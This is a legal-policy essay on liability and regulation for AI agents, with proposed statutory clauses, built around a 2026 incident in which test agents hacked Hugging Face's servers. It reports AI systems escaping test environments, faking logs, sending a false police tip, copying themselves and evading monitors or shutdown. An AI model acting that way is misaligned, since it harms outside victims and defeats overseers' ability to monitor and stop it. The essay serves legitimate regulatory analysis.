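Critics of SB 53 object that a company can obey it and still be dangerous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and mandatory measures against loss of control. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake, arguing that people who work in national security plan before an attack.

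Newsom wanted a lighter law than SB 1047. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but argued that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and could create "a false sense of security" by concentrating on the largest models. He then convened a working group of experts, which recommended transparency, including a system for reporting incidents. The group compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. By this reasoning, legislators who do not yet know which safety rules work should first require companies to disclose what they know. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, called SB 53 "a small step" that gives policymakers a foundation to build on.

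This is a reasonable argument for a disclosure law, but it depends on the law producing disclosures. In July 2026 models did nearly everything SB 53's drafters had worried about except kill or injure anyone, and the reporting duty did not apply. Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI or from researchers it admitted on its own terms. Mission Local reports that the researchers examined an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, a month after staff had seen the first warning, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A less cooperative company could have disclosed much less.

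The break-in has changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company opposed the law when California legislators were considering it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 by saying the state can update it as threats change. The Act requires the Department of Technology to review some of its definitions each year, starting on 1 January 2027, but only those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to vote again to remove the injury requirement.

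## A liability rule for acts that nobody ordered

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in early October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during a test. A person who knowingly does this usually commits a crime. If nobody at Anthropic knew of the tip, nobody there committed that crime, and California's SB 53 creates no liability for it either. A legislature that wanted to hold someone liable for such a tip would have to decide whose act it was, which acts the new rule covers, how much fault it requires, which defences a court should reject, and who may bring a case.

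The most disputed of these choices is whose act it was, because the developer trains the model but the operator gives it a task and access to other systems. In a lawsuit, the developer can blame the operator's instructions and the operator can blame the model. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

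### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. According to their press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would hold operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports only a plan to introduce it, so the wording may still change.

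The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which currently requires intentional access. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes separate provisions for operators, developers and prosecutors.

An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. Read literally, this makes the agent the reckless party, which is odd because the law does not recognise an agent's state of mind. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), however, Hawley describes the rule as making users liable for reckless deployment.

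Suppose a firm notices that its agent sometimes tries passwords it finds in old files, but keeps using the agent. Under Hawley's description, the firm is liable if it saw a substantial and unjustified risk of a break-in. Under the literal reading, a prosecutor would have to show that the firm knew a break-in would happen, which is close to what the CFAA already requires. The senators probably want Hawley's version, since the literal one would change very little.

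*Developers.* A developer would face both kinds of liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack and did not put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would make it easier to convict a developer than an operator. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

Prison for negligence is unusual in federal law, but the Clean Water Act allows it. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Edward Hanousek, a railroad supervisor in Alaska, after a worker's backhoe struck an oil pipeline and oil ran into a river. Hanousek was at home at the time, but he received six months in prison for failing to have the pipeline protected. A head of testing who left a network unsealed would be in a similar position under the Hawley–Murphy bill.

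The condition about hacking ability would exclude few developers, because most of the best models can now find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was measuring that skill when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A case over the July break-in would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, and there is fairly good evidence that they were not.

Stanciuc describes the developer's duty a little differently, as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Safeguards such as a sealed network or a person watching the test don't limit those skills. A duty to limit skills would be a problem for companies that build hacking models to help defenders find flaws in their own systems, so the bill should refer to safeguards instead.

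The bill would also have to change section 1030(g) of the CFAA, which currently bars claims under that section for negligent design of software. Otherwise a victim's claim that the developer built the agent carelessly might still fail.

The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. Congress often lets state attorneys general file civil suits under federal law, but federal prosecutors normally handle federal crimes, so the states' role is probably civil. The reference to attempts looks useful when an AI system escapes a test and the developer stops it before it harms anyone, since an attempt needs no victim. But attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime, and a developer that merely secured its test badly had no such intent.

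The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the fake police tip or to the forged summonses in the careless deployment, where a small company does not check on its invoice-collecting agent. It also would not apply to a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its model.

### Liability for careful developers

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate theory of liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would avoid this problem by making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

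Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who compared OpenAI's incident to a criminal indictment, proposed a narrower rule at Hawley's hearing. LaCasse reports that Ohm would make developers and operators strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyber incidents. For other losses, he suggested giving consumers a new right to sue under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Hugging Face's lost working hours would fall under the second proposal.

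A model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would hold developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. The group's best argument is that a victim who has to prove carelessness needs to know how the developer designed and trained the model, and the developer holds nearly all of that information. Under strict liability, the victim would not need most of it. But the group's summary refers to companies that "develop and release" the most powerful systems, so the bill might not cover a model that escapes from a test before release.

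### The AI LEAD Act

Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The senators were mostly thinking about children and chatbots, but the bill might also remove an obstacle to claims over the test escape. Ordinary product liability law does not apply there because nobody has sold or distributed the model.

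A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer as someone who designs or produces a covered product for use by a third party or for "the person's own personal or commercial use". A company that builds a model and tests it on its own computers could fit that definition. The section on developers' liability covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so a company like Hugging Face might be able to sue.

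The victim would still need one of the bill's four claims, which Bexis (2025) lists as negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The warning and warranty claims would be of little use to a stranger whose servers the model attacks. On design, Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of a defect". That would help a victim who cannot inspect the model. OpenAI could answer that its agents were good at hacking because it was testing hacking, and that the fault lay in the test environment, which is not obviously part of the product.

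The bill handles careless deployment badly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an operator is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) points out that an operator can also ask a court to be dropped from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The small company that never read its agent's letters neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it, so the claim under the bill would go to the developer, which could not have read the letters. Customers could still sue the small company for negligence under state law.

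The Future of Life Institute has drafted a similar product law for the states, but with joint and several liability among the companies in the supply chain. A victim could collect the whole sum from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. In a case like PocketOS, where an agent deleted a company's database after mistakes by several firms, this would work better than a rule that sends most claims to one of them.

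### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 is much shorter and already in force. It added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The first suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on that section. According to Humanoid Liability, an online guide to AI laws, a defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that the claimant was partly at fault, or that the defendant took ordinary care.

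Suppose a developer's model sends a false police tip, and officers break down an innocent person's door. The developer can't tell a California court that it isn't responsible because the model decided to send the tip. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen that a model doing an unrelated test would contact the police. These two arguments would sound much alike to a jury. The second will weaken over time, because each incident that companies disclose makes the next one easier to foresee.

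AB 316 therefore removes an excuse without creating a claim. A court might have rejected the excuse anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did when Air Canada blamed its chatbot. The main benefits are that claimants no longer have to spend money arguing against the excuse and no California court can accept it by mistake.

| Law or proposal | Who answers | What it covers | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
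| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Operator and developer | Hacking | Operator: knowledge or recklessness. Developer: no reasonable safeguards, and should have known the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developer | Harm to third parties | None |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer; operator if it modified or misused the system | Harm from a defective AI system | Negligence or a defect, depending on the claim |
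| AB 316 (in force) | Developer, modifier or user | Any harm in a California civil suit | Whatever the claim already requires |

### Acts that would be crimes if a human committed them

A drafter who wants to cover more than hacking could list the acts one by one, or could cover anything an AI system does that would be a crime if a human did it. SB 53 already uses the second approach, but only to define risks that developers must plan for. A liability rule written this way could use existing criminal law, which has centuries of detail on what counts as theft or forgery. It would cover the fake police tip even if nobody had predicted that a model would send one.

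Most crimes require a mental state, which is difficult to establish for an AI system. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely when a result is their "conscious object", and nobody has a reliable test for whether a model has one. A court could read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that text may not reflect what produced the action, and the July agents faked parts of their logs. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a court would have to determine what each one intended. Alston & Bird adds that a rogue agent doesn't necessarily act with malice, because it may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope.

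The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the question by judging an agent's conduct by an objective standard. A court would ask how a reasonable person would have acted, or would presume that the agent intended the results a reasonable person would expect from its act. It would then hold the people or companies behind the agent responsible. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI system. In the case of the police tip, the court would ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that the tip was false and that officers might act on it.

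An objective test is a good rule for compensation but a bad one for criminal punishment, because it turns a crime of intent into one of negligence. An engineer could be convicted of making a false report because a reasonable person in the model's position would have known it was false.

The test also needs to specify what information the imaginary human has. Otherwise Anthropic could escape liability, as it might under Ohm's comparison with an employee, because it had falsely told some of its models that everything around them was a simulation. A drafter can prevent this by telling the court to ignore anything false that the operator or developer told the system. Evaluators could still tell models that a test is a simulation, and would be liable only if the model harmed someone outside the test.

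### Giving AI agents legal duties

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal of placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights, and having developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. A particular concern is "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes a human employee might refuse to commit. The Institute for Law & AI's essay on the subject favors actual duties over a rule that treats the agent as if it were human.

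The strongest reason to prefer actual duties for AI systems is that courts could then apply the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts. That rule does not currently cover AI because software has no legal duties to breach. If a model had a duty not to break into computers, and broke into Hugging Face's while doing its assigned work, a court could hold the company it was working for liable, as it would any other employer.

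A law can make operators liable for acts by their AI agents that would be unlawful if a human committed them. This can provide the same compensation as giving agents legal duties of their own, without changing the agents' legal status. Giving agents duties would not avoid the problem of mental states either, because many legal duties depend on what somebody knew. The proposal to give agents duties would do more when a fraudster tells an agent to talk pensioners out of their savings, because an agent designed to obey the law would refuse. An instruction to obey the law may do less good with an agent that has already ignored its instructions and left its test environment, although it would give developers a clearer aim in training.

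### How other fields assign liability

In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Under a state law, AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a criminal charge and carries no fine of its own, but the department controls the company's permit.

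Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how an approved car drives itself, and it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. The car commits a "traffic infraction" if what happened would have been an offence with a person in control. The regulator can then fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the car's approval, but the company does not become guilty of dangerous driving. It can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

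Under a British law from 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. Paying the victim first would also work well for AI agents, because the operator and developer could argue over fault afterwards.

Driverless cars are an easier case. The British government approves each type of car before it can drive itself on the road, whereas almost anyone can start an AI agent without permission. A self-driving car also does much the same thing whoever is in the seat, so it makes sense to put nearly all the responsibility on the manufacturer. An AI agent's behaviour depends much more on the task and passwords its operator gives it.

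Nuclear law deals with harm that one company might be unable to pay for. Under international conventions that many countries have joined, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident and victims cannot sue its suppliers, a rule lawyers call channelling. In 2016 a Japanese court relied on this rule to reject a suit against General Electric and the other makers of the reactors at Fukushima. Channelling gives victims one defendant, and insurers have to cover only one company for each plant.

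The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private cover, which pays on behalf of anyone who is liable. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, roughly $16 billion in total. For the worst accidents, defendants must give up defences based on lack of fault. People can also recover the costs of a precautionary evacuation, even if no release follows.

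Channelling all liability to one party works less well for AI agents. The operator may be a company with ten employees and no insurance, so victims would go unpaid if it bore all the liability. The developer may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but if it were solely liable, operators would have less reason to watch their agents. Some version of the British insurance rule, in which one party pays first and recovers the money later, looks like the better model. The nuclear contributions are most useful when there is nobody to pay the victims.

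### Objections to a new rule

One objection is that liability discourages companies from testing their models and from disclosing what went wrong. The Hawley–Murphy bill partly addresses the concern about testing, because a developer that avoids learning what its agent can do may still be liable for what it should have known. Under strict liability, the developer's knowledge does not matter, so it gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

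Getting companies to disclose incidents is harder. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, two had not noticed. Suppose that a victim has a one in three chance of finding out by itself, and that its loss is $180,000. A company that confesses pays $180,000, while a company that says nothing pays $60,000 on average. For silence to cost at least as much as confessing, the law has to triple the award against a company that hid the incident. Eastland reports that on 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately or face consequences, which it didn't specify.

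Another objection is that statutes that name a technology tend to become outdated. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, hinted at this when he doubted the value of amending the CFAA. The AI LEAD Act shows the danger. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it covers any software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or assist with them, which could include much ordinary business software.

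Congress could write a neutral rule for hacking by punishing anyone who recklessly causes unauthorised access to a computer by any means. That would cover a worm and an AI agent equally, and it would make a case over the July break-in much stronger. It would also expose people who hire security testers to prosecution when a tester strays outside the agreed targets. A neutral rule would be far more dangerous for fraud and forgery, because it would make people liable for any false statement they carelessly allowed someone else to make. Naming AI keeps the rule narrow, which is worth some risk that the rule will become outdated.

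A third group, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former Trump AI adviser David Sacks, would leave the matter to existing law. Ohm himself told the senators that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, and that state tort law and the FTC could provide a basis for accountability. Bexis complains that the AI LEAD Act refers to chatbot lawsuits in which no court has yet found anyone liable. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

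This argument is strong when a careless developer has harmed an identifiable victim, and weaker when the developer was careful. It fails for criminal law, because judges cannot create new crimes. Ohm himself also asked Congress to adopt strict liability.

### An illustrative clause

The following draft combines several of these ideas. It deals only with compensation and civil penalties.

1. An operator must compensate anyone who suffers loss because its AI system did something that would be hacking, theft, fraud, forgery, assault, homicide or a false report to the authorities if a human being had done it.
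2. A court must assume that the human being knew what was in the system's instructions and records, except anything false that the operator or developer put there, and intended the results that a reasonable person would expect.
3. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating the act and repairing the damage. The court must triple the award if the operator learned of the act and did not promptly tell the victim.
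4. It is no defence that the system acted autonomously, that the operator took reasonable care, or that nobody ordered or foresaw the act.
5. An operator may recover from the developer any part of the loss that the developer's carelessness caused, whatever their contract provides.
6. If nobody operated the system, its developer must pay, unless it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent the system from running without an operator.
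7. The attorney general may sue on behalf of victims, and may seek a civil penalty even if nobody has suffered a loss.

In the directed scam, the fraudster is the operator and owes the pensioners their money. The clause adds little here, because the pensioners could already sue the fraudster, and the money has probably been spent. The developer owes them nothing under the clause. If it had to pay for every crime its customers commit, it would have to watch all of them very closely, though the Future of Life Institute might call the omission a mistake. A pensioner could still sue the developer for ordinary negligence if it had ignored obvious signs of fraud.

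In the careless deployment, the company cannot argue that it never saw the forged summonses. Most customers who paid after receiving one owed the money anyway, so their loss is small. If 60 of them each spent $250 on a lawyer before paying, the company owes $15,000. The attorney general can also seek a penalty for the summonses sent to customers who lost nothing. The company can recover some of the $15,000 from the developer if it shows that the developer knew its model tended to forge documents and did nothing, even if the developer's standard terms exclude such claims.

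In the test escape, the developer is also the operator. A victim in Hugging Face's position that spent $180,000 on its investigation would recover all of it without proving carelessness, and would recover $540,000 if the developer hid the break-in. Anthropic would probably have to pay its victims too, because the court would ignore the false statement that everything was a simulation. This is harsh on a developer that made an honest mistake, but the alternative is for the victim to pay for it. The clause does not apply if the developer catches the model outside the test environment before it touches anyone else's computer, because the model has not yet done anything on the list to an outsider.

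The clause creates no offence. A legislature could add one for a person who saw a serious risk and ran the system anyway, roughly as Hawley describes for operators. It would be wiser to leave out the bill's prison terms for developers who merely should have known of the risk.

When an ownerless model runs on hijacked computers and steals to pay for them, subsection 6 makes the developer prove that it took reasonable care. A developer that let a model copy itself out of a badly sealed test would probably lose. The hardest case is a developer that deliberately published its model for anyone to download. 葉 mentions a letter from more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that urged policymakers not to ban such models. Those companies would fight a clause that treated publication as careless. A legislature would have to settle that question in the text, because judges would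 otherwise disagree.

If the developer was careful, or nobody can tell whose model caused the harm, the victims get nothing under the clause. A fund could pay them, with every large developer contributing after a disaster, as reactor operators do under the second layer of nuclear insurance. The fund would need a rule for which developers contribute and how much, and AI has no equivalent of the list of licensed reactors.

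## Duties and government powers that apply before any harm

Liability rules do little about a disaster too large for any company to pay for, or about a model running outside anyone's control. Even if a victim of such a model wins a judgment against its developer, the judgment comes years later, and the model keeps stealing in the meantime.

A preventive duty, like the building code's rule on guard rails, makes a particular company responsible in advance and applies whether or not anyone is hurt. Under such a duty, a developer would break the law by testing a model in a badly sealed environment, and a regulator could fine the developer even if the model never got out. If the model did escape and attack an outsider unasked, the regulator could impose the fine without deciding whose act the attack was.

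Such duties help with ownerless systems mainly by preventing them. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not a copy on a stranger's computer, so the most important duty is to stop the model from copying itself there.

Congress had enacted none of the bills on this subject by early December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bills matter here mostly for their wording, because they are attempts to write the duties that existing law lacks.

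### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* reports that the posted draft dates from 13 July. The drafters therefore did not have the break-in in mind, and the bill's text reflects this.

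U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The company must operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It must keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. It must also report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

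- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

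If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, from slowing the system down to shutting it off. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, and the department must check that the company has complied. The fine is up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum fine, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after defying an order for 25 days. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

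The bill might still not have covered the July break-in, because it excludes all four incidents when they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could argue that attacking a third party's servers was not part of the test. That argument is strong for red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, but weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

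The word "goal" is another difficulty. The agents were pursuing a high score on the test, as OpenAI had told them to, but OpenAI had not intended their method. A court might treat breaking into Hugging Face as a goal in itself, but a drafter could avoid the argument by referring to a system's actions instead.

It is also unclear whether the $500 million must come from the particular model or from the company's models generally. If it must come from the particular model, the law does not cover a new model until the year after that model earns that much, and it never covers a research model that the company never sells.

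The bill might have worked better for the forbidden internet access of late May, because that happened during training, which is arguably not testing. If using the connection counted as pursuing an unintended goal, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, and Homeland Security could then have ordered the company to suspend the agents until it fixed the leak.

### The SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

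Three other bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these bills as they stood on 4 December and judges the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models'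 capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI's best defence in a hacking prosecution is that nobody intended the break-in, but under this rule that fact would be part of Hugging Face's case against the company.

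The word "unintended" leaves open whose intention counts, though. In the directed scam, the fraudster intends the agent to cheat pensioners and the developer does not. If only the developer's intention counts, the rule would make developers pay for nearly all misuse. If the operator's intention also counts, the developer would owe nothing for the scam but might have to pay for the forged summonses in the careless deployment. The small company running the agent could have caught those by reading the agent's letters, so a good rule would let the developer recover money from a careless operator.

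The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Its original July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers decisions to use a model internally, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. The text adopts much of SB 53's language but, unlike SB 53, would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It does not define loss of control.

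The largest developers would also need an assessment by a government-licensed private organisation. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both probability and size. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $150 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $150 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse to accept a risk that large, and the people who bear it are not necessarily the ones who benefit.

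Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her former partner on it, Republican Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require every company to have them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. But a release licence does not by itself apply to a model that a company never intends to release, such as one of the two models in the July break-in.

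The SAFE AI Act's worst flaw is its timetable. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, two years after the break-in.

### A ban, and a bill that only orders standards

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban avoids the question of fault, but its drafters must instead decide which traits to list. Reason magazine argued in November that the list would criminalize today's AI.

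The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish standards for organisations that use AI agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would cover a constantly updated inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. Tamper-proof logs are a good idea, since the July agents faked parts of theirs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

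If each bill had been in force at the start of 2026, the effects before July would have been roughly these:

| Bill | Mechanism | Effect before the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down, reports, federal orders | An off switch, which OpenAI presumably had. Perhaps a report on the May internet access by about 10 June |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and standards, liability | Government tests of both models, if running them in an evaluation counts as internal deployment |
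| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Published framework, audits, licensed assessors | An audited plan for handling a loss of control, largely in OpenAI's own words |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Approval needed to release GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not to test the research model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition and pause | Probably no work on the research model at all |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards | Advice on logs and inventories, which OpenAI could have ignored unless it wanted a federal contract |

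### Defining loss of control

A duty to prevent or report loss of control needs a definition of "loss of control" that engineers can check and judges can apply. Drafters can define the term by what happens to people, what the model does, or which safeguards are missing.

A definition based on outcomes is the easiest to apply, because a court only has to count deaths or dollars. The Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million works this way, as does SB 53's injury requirement. Suppose an airline lets a model schedule its crews, and a mistake grounds enough flights to cost the airline $100 million. Staff see the problem within minutes and switch the model off. The Kill Switch Act would count this as an incident even though nobody lost control of the model. But a definition based on outcomes would miss a model that has copied itself onto a hijacked computer and has not yet hurt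 anyone. By the time that model causes enough harm to qualify, shutting it down may be impossible.

A definition based on behaviour would cover the copying, and it can apply before any harm. But it also covers tests meant to bring out bad behaviour. Evaluators testing whether a model resists shutdown might build an imitation office network, tell the model that they are about to replace it, and watch it disable the off switch. Nothing real is at risk in such a test, but a developer that had to treat the result as a loss of control would have a reason to run fewer safety tests.

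Under the Kill Switch Act, a model's concealment of its conduct is an incident, but the 15-day period begins only when the company becomes aware of it. The law is therefore less likely to apply to a model that hides its conduct well.

Closer monitoring helps, but it also produces false alarms. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, one of which involves real concealment, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. Requiring a report on every alarm would overwhelm the regulator, so the law should require developers to investigate alarms and report the ones that turn out to be real.

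Loss of control could be defined by missing safeguards, so that a developer has lost control whenever it lacks a working off switch, a complete log or a sealed network. Inspectors can check these things in advance, and the checks depend less on the model's honesty. But if the log server fails for an hour while a model with no internet connection translates recipes, the developer would count as having lost control even though nobody is in danger. The definition would also have missed part of what went wrong at OpenAI, where on 27 June the monitoring tool worked but people made a bad decision with the information it gave them.

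A statute could use each kind of definition where it works best. Missing safeguards suit the duties that apply every day, because an inspector can check them. Behaviour suits reports and emergency orders, and outcomes can determine the size of the penalty. For the part about behaviour, a clause might read:

1. An AI system is out of control if, without its operator's permission, it:
   - uses a computer, account or network that the operator has no right to use;
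   - copies its own weights, or starts another copy of itself;
   - disables, evades or gives false information to a monitor or shutdown mechanism; or
   - keeps acting more than ten minutes after an authorised person orders it to stop.
2. What a system does in a test does not count if the tester described the test in writing beforehand and the system affected only computers that the tester owned or had permission to use.
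3. A company knows whatever a reasonable review of its records would have shown.

This clause exempts the imitation office network but not the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no right to use Hugging Face's servers. The Kill Switch Act's blanket exemption for structured testing does not distinguish the two as clearly. An inspector can check the ten-minute rule by ordering a stop without warning and timing it.

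Under the clause, an agent that tries an old password it found in a file would still count as out of control, even if it gained nothing. A regulator could let companies report such minor cases together once a month. A model that deceives even a careful reviewer would also escape notice, which is a reason to use outside evaluators and to keep the logs on a computer that the model cannot reach.

### Objections to the bills

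Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem. It is meant for a machine too powerful to control, whereas in July a company disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment. She would instead require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to outsiders. She is largely right about July, because staff cannot use an off switch to stop an attack they have not noticed. But a kill switch costs a company little to maintain, and if one is ever needed, nobody will have time to build it.

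Most AI rules also ignore what companies do with their models internally, as Klonick points out. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting that request, but it would not remove the danger, because government evaluators would then be running risky tests themselves. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute's own staff.

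Another worry is that officials could shut down a lawful product on a vague ground. The Kill Switch Act does not define a "high-stakes context", nobody has a reliable way to detect a model's "intention", and a government that disliked a company could stretch both terms. This objection is serious, but the bill should be compared with the powers the government already uses. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that this amounts to a kill switch with serious due-process problems. The bill would at least require a finding that an incident had occurred and a report to Congress. It should also bar officials from using export controls to avoid those steps.

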